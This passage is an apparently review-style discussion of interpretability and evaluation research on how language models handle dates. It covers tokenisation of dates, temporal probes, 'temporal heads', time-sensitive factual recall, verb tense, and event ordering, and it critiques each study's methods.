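The same date can break up differently depending on how someone writes it. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show how the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3 splits 10 October 2034:

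| Language | Written form | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| English | October 10, 2034 | October · 1 · 0 · , · 2 · 0 · 3 · 4 |
| Chinese | 2034年10月10日 | 2 · 0 · 3 · 4 · 年 · 1 · 0 · 月 · 1 · 0 · 日 |
| Hausa | Oktoba 10, 2034 | O · kt · oba · 1 · 0 · , · 2 · 0 · 3 · 4 |

The English month name stays whole, but the name in Hausa, a West African language, becomes three fragments that mean nothing by themselves. The splits can be worse in dates without separators. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example 10271606, which is 27 October 1606 in American order. Llama 3's tokeniser splits it into "102", "716" and "06", so the middle piece contains the end of the day and the start of the year.

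### Putting a year back together

When 2002 is split into the tokens "200" and "2", only the last token of the year can draw on the whole year, as with a name. At "200", the text might still turn out to be 2002, 2009 or "200 people", and "2" starts out the same in 2002, 1902 and "2 apples". An attention head therefore has to bring information from "200" to "2" to reassemble the year.

Researchers call this reassembly detokenisation and have mostly studied it with ordinary words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes an experiment that split words such as "cats", normally a single token, into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". The activation at the last piece came to resemble the one for the intact word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison on Llama 2 7B, with a pool of 8,933 words. This comparison isn't possible for 2002 in these models because they have no single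 token for the year.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe on the last piece of a long number could identify the piece just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell close to zero for the fifth piece back. A year split into "200" and "2" has only one earlier piece to identify. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), probes on the last piece of numbers up to 999,999 could also recover the remainder after division by 10,000, which depends on digits in earlier pieces.

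Bhatia and colleagues looked for the layer where the pieces of a full date come together. They asked four Qwen2.5 models whether two dates in different formats, such as 20250314 and 14/03/2025, were the same, and fitted a probe to each layer's activation at the end of the question. This table gives the first layer where the probe reached 80% accuracy, and how far through the model that layer is.

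| Model | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 | Dates from 2025 to 2599 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12 (50%) | never | 12 (50%) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15 (54%) | 16 (57%) | 15 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8 (22%) | 21 (58%) | 8 (22%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 (14%) | 17 (61%) | 4 (14%) |

The researchers conclude that larger models join the pieces of a date earlier. This isn't true of recent dates, and the design of the test may explain why. If the researchers drew the unequal dates independently, two dates from between 1600 and 2010 would share the first two digits of the year about 24% of the time. A probe that compared only those digits would be right about every equal pair and 76% of the unequal ones, or 88% overall. Every year from 2010 to 2025 begins with 20, so for those dates the probe would have to use the rest of the date.

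The results for recent dates are therefore the better guide to the layer by which a model has combined the parts of a date. For these dates, the three models that reached the threshold did so a little over halfway through their layers. They may combine the parts earlier, since the probe can only succeed once the model has also compared the dates and passed the result to the end of the question.

### Do badly cut dates lead to wrong answers?

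Bhatia and colleagues measure how badly a tokeniser cuts a date with the date fragmentation ratio:

F = 0.10 S + 0.10 D + 0.05 (N − N₀) + 0.30 θ

S is 1 if the tokeniser splits the year, month or day, and D is 1 if it loses the separators. N is the number of tokens, and N₀ is the number in an ideal division into year, month, day and separators. θ measures how much the actual and ideal tokens differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have none in common. Llama 3's split into "102", "716", "06" has as many tokens as the ideal "10", "27", "1606" but shares none of them, so F is 0.10 + 0.30, or 0.40.

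Accuracy on questions about dated facts correlated with F at −0.61 across six models and four periods, and at −0.42 across six models and six formats. GPT-4o mini, for example, answered 71% of questions correctly when dates were written like 14/03/2025 and 61% when they were written like 14032025.

The correlations are weak evidence that the way tokenisers split dates causes the errors, because the models differ in many other ways. The published numbers also seem to include copying errors, since 12 of the 36 accuracies for different formats match, to two decimal places, accuracies that another table gives for different periods, mostly for other models.

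The ratio also penalises any departure from how people divide a date, though that division may not matter to a model. Tokenisers that split numbers into single digits score worst, but *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single digits gave better arithmetic.

Singh and Strouse have stronger evidence, because they changed the pieces without changing the model. Adding commas to numbers of seven to nine digits forces GPT-3.5 to group the digits from the right, and this raised its accuracy at addition from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, but separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help. Most of the errors without separators came from sums where the answer had more digits than either of the numbers added, so its pieces didn't line up with theirs. When the answer was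 no longer than the numbers added, the two groupings were about equally accurate. Adding ten years to 1902 doesn't change the number of digits, so this weakness should rarely affect years.

### Tokenisation or the geometry of time?

Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's accuracy depends more on how its tokeniser splits dates or on how regularly its activations encode them. They took 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and whether an event came before or after a date, translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote each date in four formats, for a total of 15,000 questions. Three were the international form (2023-07-03), a local numeric form and one with the month spelled out or marked. The fourth was a longer phrase in English and German, a traditional lunar date in Chinese, and a date with Islamic months in Arabic and Hausa.

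The researchers measured fragmentation with a new version of the ratio, using weights fitted to ratings by five students. Some of the scores are odd. Gemma 3 scores 0.53 for "October 10, 2034" and 0.75 for "10 October 2034", although it splits the day, month and year the same way in both. To study the geometry, the researchers fitted linear probes to activations for the years 1990 to 2024 and called the R² temporal linearity. With only 35 years, this score means little unless it is calculated on years held out from the fitting. In their plots of a Qwen3 model, the years form nearly straight paths by layer 21 in English, German and Chinese but not in Hausa. A path that bends over centuries can still look almost straight over 35 years.

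The table gives each language's correlations across models. For comparison, it also gives the amount of text in a large web collection and the accuracy of one model.

| Language | Web text (GB) | Fragmentation and date arithmetic | Linearity and overall accuracy | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 | −0.17 | 0.77 | 66.7% |
| German | 66 | weak | 0.44 | 64.3% |
| Chinese | 47 | weak | 0.75 | 65.0% |
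| Arabic | 28 | −0.89 | 0.34 | 49.0% |
| Hausa | 0.3 | −0.97 | 0.10 | 41.3% |

A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models showed the same split. In English, German and Chinese, linearity predicted correct answers better than fragmentation did (coefficients of 0.087 and 0.009). In Arabic and Hausa, fragmentation predicted errors more strongly (−0.126). Bhatia and colleagues conclude that models often fail to recover the day, month and year in poorly resourced languages, and that in well-resourced languages they are limited by how well they represent those components.

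Fragmentation can't explain why models do worse in Hausa than in English, because the paper's own scores for ordinary Gregorian dates show worse fragmentation in English for all 14 tokenisers listed. It might still explain why some models do worse than others in Hausa, but there are large exceptions. Gemma 3 4B has a fragmentation ratio of 0.33 and got 46% of the Hausa questions right, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B has a ratio of 0.13 and got 2%. These accuracy figures cover all three tasks, so they don't directly contradict the correlation for date arithmetic. Differences in how much Hausa the models saw in training could also be part of the explanation.

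The second half is more plausible but also rests on correlation. Better models may both represent years in a straighter line and answer more accurately, without one causing the other. Removing the directions used by an almost perfect date probe hardly affected how well Gemma 2 2B counted days, so a model does not necessarily calculate with a clear encoding of dates. Some of the scores may not reflect skill with dates at all, since Qwen3 14B got 19% in English and the much smaller Qwen3 4B got 55%.

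### Other calendars and future dates

Unfamiliar calendars sometimes make tokenisation worse. Qwen3's fragmentation ratio for Chinese dates rises from 0.32 in the Gregorian calendar to 0.61 in the lunar one, but for English dates it falls from 0.44 to 0.31 in the Islamic calendar.

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Indian Shaka. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date ten days later in another. The models averaged 34.5%, which overstates their ability because the correct answer to every yes/no question was "yes". All six scored higher when starting from a Gregorian date, by 4 to 17 percentage points.

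Accuracy also dropped sharply for future dates. A likely reason is that few texts convert such dates. Tokenisation can't be the main reason in Qwen2.5 72B, which splits every year, past or future, into four digits. When Miao and colleagues let GPT-4o write code that called a calendar converter, accuracy rose to 95% and stayed high for future dates. GPT-4o could evidently read the dates and set up the problem, so the main difficulty was the conversion itself.

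Language models have more trouble with Japanese calendar dates when a calculation crosses from one emperor's era to the next. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and models trained mainly on Japanese converted single years almost perfectly, but did worse on questions such as what date comes ten years after 19 September, Heisei 27. The answer is 19 September, Reiwa 7, because the Heisei era ended in its 31st year. A common error was to add the ten years correctly but miss the end of the era, giving a year like "Heisei 37". In one Japanese model with public training data, accuracy on four era changes had a correlation of 0.996 with how often years of the later era appear in that data. Four points are very few, but the result fits the idea that models learn such changes from examples.

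### Telling a misread date from a failed calculation

In *Date Fragments*, ten models recognised that two written forms gave the same date 88% to 97% of the time but answered only 24% to 65% of date arithmetic questions correctly. Misreading the date therefore seems to cause few of the arithmetic errors, although a bias towards answering "yes" could have inflated the recognition scores.

Han and Liu (2026), in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, asked models different questions about the same dates. The traditional Chinese day count names days in a repeating cycle of 60. When eleven open models had to answer immediately, they named 0% to 4% of the days correctly, no better than always giving the most common answer. But the models with at least 4 billion weights gave the right weekday for 34% to 84% of the same dates, so these models could read them. Their wrong weekdays were mostly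 one day off, and Han and Liu suspect that the models were recalling weekdays from text rather than counting.

To name a day in the 60-day cycle, a model has to know the name of one date and count the days from it, often a large number. The first name fell on 1 October 1949, so 1 December 1949, which is 61 days later, has the second name. When the models could reason in writing, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights stated a correct starting point in at most 1% of their attempts. Two newer Qwen3.8 models did so in at least 99% and counted correctly in 94% to 97%. Claude Opus 5.5 named 98% of the days correctly. Giving Qwen3 32B the rules for counting days raised its accuracy only from 2% to 29%, so the starting point wasn't its only problem.

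A model can also calculate correctly and then write the answer in the wrong form. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests this with time zones and clock changes, such as when clocks go forward and one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. On computer-generated questions, detailed instructions on the answer format raised the share of Phi-4's answers in a valid format from 75% to 98%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 41% to 36%. On more natural questions, the share in a valid format rose from 54% to 100%, and the share correct rose from 28% to 45%. Some of Phi-4's original errors on the natural questions may have been only in format, but the instructions also explained the clock rules, which could account for part of the gain.

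## Facts that are true only at certain times

When a fact changes over time, a model may have learned several answers that were each true once. It has to read the date in the prompt correctly and then use it to choose among those answers. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single right completion until the prompt gives a year. The same is true of prompts about presidents and chief executives.

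### From the year to the answer

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced the influence of the year in a prompt through four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their prompts put the date first, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and covered the years 2010 to 2020. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly for at least two years in which the correct answers differed, and mostly compared each prompt with a copy that differed only in the year.

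To find where the model uses the year, the researchers blocked some tokens from attending to it, a few layers at a time. In the early and middle layers, blocking the name's tokens made the right answer less probable. From the middle layers on, blocking the last token, "for", did the same. Blocking "played" made little difference. Information about the year therefore reaches the answer by two routes, one through the name and one straight to the last token.

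On the route through the name, the activation at the end of "Ronaldo" comes to depend on the year. Copying that activation from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt should shift the model's answer towards Real Madrid and away from Juventus, and swaps of this kind had the expected effect in all four models. When a question also had answers for other years, their scores hardly changed. Attention heads then carry the information to the last token, and the words "played for" influence which heads do so. Niwa and colleagues picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the name depended most on such words. Removing what these heads carried from the name changed the model's top answer on 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for similar heads chosen at random.

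To isolate the direct route, they calculated what the last token's attention reads from the year in each prompt and added the difference to the run with the other year. This closed 37% to 49% of the gap between the two prompts in how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other, but at most 1% when they also froze the neurons at the last token. Attention evidently carries the year to the last token, where neurons in the upper layers turn "2010" into a preference for Real Madrid.

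The effects of the two routes add up almost exactly, and together they account for 69% to 90% of the year's influence. The route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined effect for offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. This route exists only when the date comes before the name, because these models process text from left to right. Niwa and colleagues did not test other word orders.

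### Temporal heads

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, had already looked for individual attention heads that handle dated facts. They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, and Phi-3 mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. Their method, circuit analysis, treats a model as a network. Its nodes are attention heads and layers of neurons, and its edges are the connections between them. The aim is to find the small part of the network, or circuit, that produces a particular answer. For an edge e and a year T, the score is

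S(e, T) = log p(right answer for T) − log p(right answer for T, without e)

Park and colleagues kept edges that scored above 0.1, meaning that removing the edge lowers the probability of the right answer by at least about 10%. To rank the edges, they combined ablation with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes. They contrasted prompts for one year with prompts for another to highlight edges that helped distinguish the years.

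"Does Time Have Its Place? Temporal Heads: Where Language Models Recall Time-specific Information" builds circuits for facts about eight subjects, including David Beckham's teams and the presidents of South Korea, as they stood in 1999, 2004 and 2009. It also builds circuits for four kinds of unchanging fact, such as the colour of a fruit's inside. Most of the neuron layers appeared in both sets of circuits. A few attention heads, called temporal heads, appeared in almost every circuit for dated facts and in none for unchanging ones. They were head 0 in layer 15 and head 3 in layer 18 of Llama 2, head 15 in layer 17 of Qwen1.5, and head 13 in layer 10 of Phi-3. In Llama 2, these heads attend mainly to the date and the subject that follows it.

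The circuits only roughly reproduce the behaviour of the full models. When both favour the right answer but the circuit's preference is weaker, the circuit scores 100 × exp(−d), where d is the share of the model's preference that is lost. A circuit that lost nearly all of the preference would still score about 37. The circuits for dated facts averaged 55 in Llama 2, 41 in Qwen1.5 and 67 in Phi-3.

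Ablation is a better test. Park and colleagues set the temporal heads to zero and measured the probability of the right answer among the answers that were right in some year on the list. The table gives this probability (in %) before and after ablation.

| Facts | Llama 2 7B | Qwen1.5 7B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' teams | 41.9 → 40.0 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 24.4 → 24.8 |
| Presidents | 80.7 → 75.6 | 57.2 → 49.4 | 72.1 → 69.6 |
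| Chief executives | 27.5 → 21.3 | 19.6 → 16.6 | 30.8 → 30.7 |
| Defence budgets | 13.5 → 13.3 | 11.5 → 10.3 | 73.7 → 11.5 |
| Highest-grossing films | 23.1 → 9.4 | 16.7 → 10.8 | 21.4 → 21.6 |
| GDP | 10.4 → 10.7 | 9.6 → 9.5 | 12.2 → 11.7 |
| Inflation | 10.8 → 9.3 | 10.0 → 10.3 | 13.5 → 11.8 |
| Average of dated facts | 29.7 → 25.6 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 35.4 → 26.0 |
| Average of unchanging facts | 61.8 → 61.7 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 59.8 → 60.6 |

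The averages fit the idea of specialised heads. Scores fell by 3 to 9 points on dated facts, almost nothing on unchanging facts, and at most 0.6 points on general trivia. But the drops on dated facts vary widely by topic. Phi-3's drop comes almost entirely from defence budgets, and without them it shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7. In Llama 2, nearly half the drop comes from films, a list of only 33 questions. Scores on athletes' teams barely changed in any model. Scores on GDP and inflation had little room to fall, since those lists cover 11 years and guessing among 11 different answers would give about 9%.

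Ablating the layer 18 head in Llama 2 did much more damage to the answer for South Korea's president in 2004 than in 2002. Park and colleagues report no ablations of other heads, so it is hard to say how unusual damage of this size is.

Later searches for temporal heads have had mixed results. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) repeated the method on three newer models. They found three temporal heads in Gemma 2 2B, all in the first eight layers, but none in Qwen3 4B or Llama 3.2 1B. Niwa and colleagues selected heads whose attention to the name changed most with the year. Removing what those heads carried from the name changed the top answer on only 2% to 5% of prompts, fewer than when they did the same to random heads. This doesn't refute Park and colleagues, who chose heads by a different criterion,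 but it does suggest that the year mostly changes what the name's activation contains rather than which heads read it.

### Dates in words, and stronger dates

Temporal heads seem to respond to time and not only to digits, since they did not appear in the circuits for Roman numerals or for the number of sides of a shape. When Park and colleagues replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", the same heads appeared in the circuits, though some fell below the usual threshold. The heads therefore seem to respond to worded dates too, but less strongly. The evidence for worded dates comes only from the circuits, because the ablation results don't cover them.

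Park and colleagues then tried to correct wrong answers by adjusting single heads. For example, Llama 2 named Vladimir Putin as Russia's president in 2009, but the president was Dmitry Medvedev. They took a head's value at the date in prompts about 2009 that the model answered well. They then multiplied this value by 1, 3 or 6 and added it at the date in the prompt about Russia. After this change, the model answered Medvedev. The temporal head in layer 18 corrected more answers than any other head in Llama 2. The temporal head also did best in Qwen1.5, but in Phi-3 the method hardly worked with any head.

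If both prompts open with "In 2009", the attention head has processed the same words when it reaches the date, so its value is the same in both. Adding a multiple of that value only strengthens the existing signal, making it two, four or seven times as strong. The experiment suggests that Llama 2 sometimes gives the date too little weight, but it doesn't show that the head can move an answer to a different year.

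### Is it the same encoding that the probes read?

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes read a year from a person's name, whereas temporal heads respond to a year in the prompt. The probes and the heads could depend on the same date direction, but none of these experiments tests that. A direct test would fit a date direction to names, change the value along that direction at "2010" in the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and check whether the model names a different club.

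Niwa and colleagues estimated the average change that a year makes to the activations of other subjects, and added it to the activations of the name in the prompt. This recovered at most about a quarter of the effect of copying in the true activation. It should have recovered much more if the year moved every name along a common date direction. This is indirect evidence, but by the end of the name the model seems to have computed something closer to "Ronaldo at Real Madrid" than to "Ronaldo, 2010". A common encoding is more plausible on the direct route, where the last token reads the year itself, but the experiment didn't test that route.

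The other result supports some sharing. Govindan and colleagues used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate a layer's output from its input. In Gemma 2 2B, some of the features that respond to a written year also respond to people, places and events from around that time. One feature in layer 7, for example, responds to the coronavirus pandemic. The pattern was much less clear in Llama 3.2 1B. The test covers only 2015 to 2024, and each feature's scores are rescaled to peak at 1, however little they vary. A feature that links 2020 to the pandemic could also reflect an ordinary association between words rather than a representation of a timeline.

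Gemma depends on features for written years. Govindan and colleagues reversed the effect of 31 features that are active for every year from 2020 to 2024, such as one for years starting with "20". F1, a measure of word overlap with the expected answer, fell from about 0.9 to between 0.30 and 0.49. Reversing the effect of 31 random features gave an F1 of 0.74 to 0.83. Strengthening the features for a particular year moved undated answers only slightly towards that year.

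### When the prompt gives no date

People often ask who holds an office without naming a year, and presumably want the current holder. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested which year models' answers to such questions match best. Its 20,148 questions, drawn from Wikipedia tables, each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The paper compared a model's answer to each question with the correct one for every year. Llama 2 70B's training data ends in September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019.

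That peak is only a tendency, because the answers were scattered over many years. Llama 2's F1 (here out of 100) was 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 against those for whichever year fitted best. Taking the best of about 17 different answers also gives credit for chance overlaps, so the second figure overstates the model's knowledge. Still, many of the answers that were wrong for 2022 had been right in earlier years. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model is less likely to give the latest facts because less text mentions them.

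Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five examples to the prompt raised the score for 2022 to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, but no dates, raised it to 27.9. The score against the best-fitting year hardly changed, so the fine-tuning mainly affected which of its known answers the model gave. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not produce this shift, which rules out the question format as the cause. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) reports similar gains in Llama 2 models from adding activations in the lower layers, without fine-tuning.

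Newer models still prefer older answers, but the strength of this preference depends heavily on which facts are tested. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines changes of office holder in four base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families. Phan and Nguyen (2026) report in *ViAdminShift* that, in 4% to 10% of the changes studied, the models preferred the old holder although they could produce the new one. Putting a date before the prompt recovered the new holder in 61% to 81% of these cases. Replacing the activation at a single layer changed the answer in 72% to 85%, so the newer fact was available to the models. The answers to Zhao and colleagues' questions change far more often than most offices change hands, which probably explains part of their more dramatic result.

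Phan and Nguyen studied Vietnam's merger of its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, which changed thousands of facts at once. At least 20 of the 67 models they tested had information about the reform. Yet when the question was which province an old address is in, 14 of those 20 named only the new province in no more than 11% of their answers. Adding a date after the reform raised this share to as much as 100%. The wording may explain some of the effect, because an address in the old form suggests that the question is about the old map. For most models, a date in the question worked better than the same date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

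Models also differ in how old their default answers are. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B relied more on outdated answers than GPT-4o mini did, and that larger Qwen models gave more current answers than smaller ones. Even a current answer may come without the right date. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), eight models scored an average of 21.7 points lower when they also had to date the answer correctly.

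A model's default answers therefore don't reveal a single year that it treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two ways of inferring such a year from models' factual knowledge. Neither gave a clean result, but verb tense did.

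## Verb tense and the order of events

Texts often place events in time without giving a date. "She swam" puts the swim in the past, and "She ate after she swam" also gives the order of two events. A model could use this information without representing the year of either event, so its encodings of tense and order may be largely unrelated to the date direction.

### A verb's form and the time it refers to

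Researchers probed language models for tense several years before they probed them for dates. In a standard test from 2018, a probe classifies the main verb of a sentence as past or present. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (Alajrami and Aletras, 2022) cites a probe accuracy of 90.0% on BERT and 63.8% on BERT with untrained weights, which suggests that BERT learns to represent tense.

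Their experiments make the high score less impressive. They trained versions of BERT on several tasks, including predicting a random label for each hidden word, which gave the model nothing to learn. In the largest version, the probe identified tense much less accurately after this training than after ordinary word prediction (72.1% compared with 88.5%). In the smallest version, there was almost no difference (85.5% compared with 86.4%). The probe was a small neural network trained on 100,000 sentences, so, like a probe on written dates, it could presumably learn to recognise the words themselves.

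*TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) used probes and interventions to study tense in Llama 3.1 8B. It covered English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Thai. A program extracted simple clauses from annotated texts and put each into the past, present and future tenses, as in "We lacked sufficient information", "We lack sufficient information" and "We will lack sufficient information". The researchers then fitted a linear probe to each layer's activation at the main verb.

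The probes could detect tense from the early layers on. This is unsurprising for the past tense, because "lacked" and "lack" are different words. The future tense is more informative, because the main verb is "lack" in both "we lack" and "we will lack", so the model has to get the difference from "will".

Probes fitted to one language worked best on related languages, and transfer peaked around layer 25 of 32. They transferred well among the Romance languages, though less well for French, and poorly to Hindi and Thai. When the researchers trained a probe on seven languages and tested it on the eighth, accuracy was highest for the past tense. Accuracy for the present and future fell towards chance in the Romance languages and Thai. The paper concludes that the model has a language-agnostic encoding of tense, but these results support that mainly for the past. Thai is also an odd test case,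 because its verbs don't change with tense and separate words mark the time.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues looked for where the model uses tense by giving it a complete sentence, such as "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", followed by the same sentence cut off just before "ate". They added random noise to the input vectors of the verbs, which made "ate" less probable, and then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. Restoring the output of the attention heads around layer 16 did the most to make "ate" probable again. However, the model only has to copy "ate" from the first sentence, so layer 16 may be where it copies the word rather than where it uses the tense.

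They also used a sparse autoencoder to find tense features, and multiplied the activity of those features in layers 15 and 16. They tested the effect with multiple-choice questions that opened with a time cue. For example, the options for "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" were "barks", "barked" and "will bark". The table gives accuracy in English for the setting that helped the intended tense most.

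| Features strengthened fivefold | Past questions | Present questions | Future questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 39% | 76% |
| Past | 84% | 36% | 85% |
| Present | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| Future | 83% | 38% | 87% |

The past features raised accuracy on future questions by nine points, three times as much as on past questions. If they simply pushed the model towards past verbs, it should have started choosing "barked" after "Tomorrow" too, and accuracy on future questions should have fallen. The past features may therefore help the model act on the time cue, whichever tense the cue calls for. The present features look more like a push towards one tense, because they raised accuracy on present questions and lowered it on past ones. Switching features off lowered accuracy on the intended tense by at most three points, so the model can mostly do without them.

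Strengthening the English features also raised accuracy in German, from 60% to 72% for the present tense and from 63% to 68% for the past. For the future tense, it did not raise accuracy above the original 44%.

A verb's tense can also differ from the time it refers to. The verb is in the present tense in both "The train leaves tomorrow", which is about the future, and "In July 1969, Armstrong steps onto the Moon", which is about the past. In TenseLoC's sentences, tense and time always agree, with "yesterday" before past verbs and "tomorrow" before future ones, so a probe for the verb's form and a probe for the time meant would get the same score. Fitting a probe to ordinary sentences and testing it on "The train leaves tomorrow" could separate the two. When Van Adrichem and colleagues swapped a year subspace, the tense of the next verb shifted, which shows that a model can connect tense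 and time.

### Comparing two years in GPT-2

GPT-2 small splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32". After the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next token should therefore be a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured how well the model follows this rule with the score

(total probability of endings above the start year) − (total probability of the other endings)

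which runs from −100% to 100%. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts with different years and 120 nouns, such as "war" and "dynasty".

They used path patching to find the parts of the model responsible. Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections unchanged. They took the replacement values from the same prompt with a start year ending in 01. With these values, a component that favours endings after the start year will favour everything from 02 upwards, including 15, which is wrong for a war that began in 1732.

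The circuit has two stages. First, seven attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt. They are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1, written as layer and head, with layers numbered from 0 to 11. These heads attend to "32", and their output favours "32" over every other token. The neurons in layers 8 to 11 then use this output to favour later endings. Layers 9 and 10 raise every ending above 32, and layer 11 raises roughly the next 50 years, perhaps because few wars last longer. Layer 8 acts mainly through layers 9 to 11. Patching its direct contribution to the output lowered performance by 14%, and patching its contribution through those later layers lowered it by 39%.

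When Hanna and colleagues gave the true start year only to this circuit and the 01 version to the rest of the model, the score was still 72.7%. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses this circuit as a reference case and reports that random circuits from elsewhere in the model also scored below zero.

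The comparison requires several neurons, because each neuron's output weights are fixed. A neuron always raises and lowers the same endings, and its activation changes only how strongly. For example, one neuron might raise every ending above 40 and be active for start years in the thirties, while another raises every ending above 60 and is active for start years in the fifties. Together, they move the cutoff up as the start year gets later, roughly as the comparison requires. The ten most important of layer 10's 3,072 neurons are enough to produce a rough version of the comparison.

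The start years also lie in order along an arc in the input to these neurons, but the circuit depends on it less than one might expect. Removing the principal components that contain the arc had little effect. Erasing from the heads' output everything a linear probe could read about the start year lowered the score only to 64.7%.

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts. With 1732 as the number given, the results were:

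| Prompt | GPT-2's preference | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Later years (right) | Nearly the same |
| a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Higher prices (right) | Mostly the same |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Higher numbers (right) | The same, with additions |
| "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Later years (wrong) | The same |
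| "lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Higher numbers (wrong) | The same |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32 again (wrong) | Different |

The circuit works for prices and fails for years BC, so it produces larger numbers rather than tracking time. It also doesn't switch to smaller numbers when the sentence gives the end of the war first. Hanna and colleagues place it between memorised answers and real arithmetic. They studied only one small model, so larger models may compare years differently, and their main prompts always used two years from the same century.

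### Order of mention and order of happening

Many texts give the order of events without any numbers. Each of these sentences mentions eating first:

| Sentence | What happened first |
|---|---|
| She ate before she swam. | Eating |
| She ate after she swam. | Swimming |
| After she ate, she swam. | Eating |
| Before she ate, she swam. | Swimming |

A model that always chose the event mentioned first would get two of the four right. A model would also get two right if it looked only at the conjunction and took "before" to mean that eating came first and "after" to mean that swimming did. To get all four right, a model has to work out which event the conjunction introduces. Tense can also show that the event mentioned second happened first, as in "She ate. She had swum", but TenseLoC covers only the simple past, present and future.

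The evidence from inside text models concerns the order in which a text mentions things. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the whole of Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which passage had appeared earlier. The models were right at least 70% of the time when the passages were far apart in the book, and did worse when they were close together. People who had recently read the book showed the same pattern.

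Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the book in blocks of four sentences, so the models weren't relying mainly on the plot. To find what the models used instead, the researchers gave them a long list of random nouns, which has an order but no story. For each attention head, the researchers took the direction along which its activations varied most over the list. In one head of the 8B model (layer 8, head 11), passages from other texts also fell in order along this direction, both when the model first read them and when they came up again in the question.

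Removing this single direction from the head's output at the two passages brought accuracy close to chance. Making it 1.75 times as strong raised accuracy by up to 9%. The 70B model has a similar head in layer 14, and smaller experiments found one in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The interventions are good causal evidence that the direction encodes position in the text. In a story with a flashback, however, this encoding would place the flashback after events that happened later.

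Interventions also work on audio language models. In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), moving a sound's activation along a time direction reversed 71% to 84% of the before/after answers that were originally inconsistent with the move. But a recording presents sounds in the order they happen, so this result can't separate the order of presentation from the order of events either.

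The evidence on how models order events in written stories is only behavioural. Older datasets such as MATRES compare just the starting points of events, because people agree on those more often. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) tested finer distinctions in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote 360 stories with a median of 17 events and had five models classify every pair of events in each story using 13 possible relations, including "before", "meets" (one event ends exactly as the other starts), "overlaps" and "during".

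Always answering "before" would be right for 60.7% of the pairs. No model reached that score under the original rules, mainly because the models had to write their answers as a large grid, and one extra symbol made a whole row unusable. The table therefore covers only the pairs for which each model gave a usable answer. These pairs come disproportionately from short stories. The table leaves out Mistral Nemo, which gave almost no usable answers.

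| Model | Accuracy | Always answering "before" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 58.5% | 62.4% |
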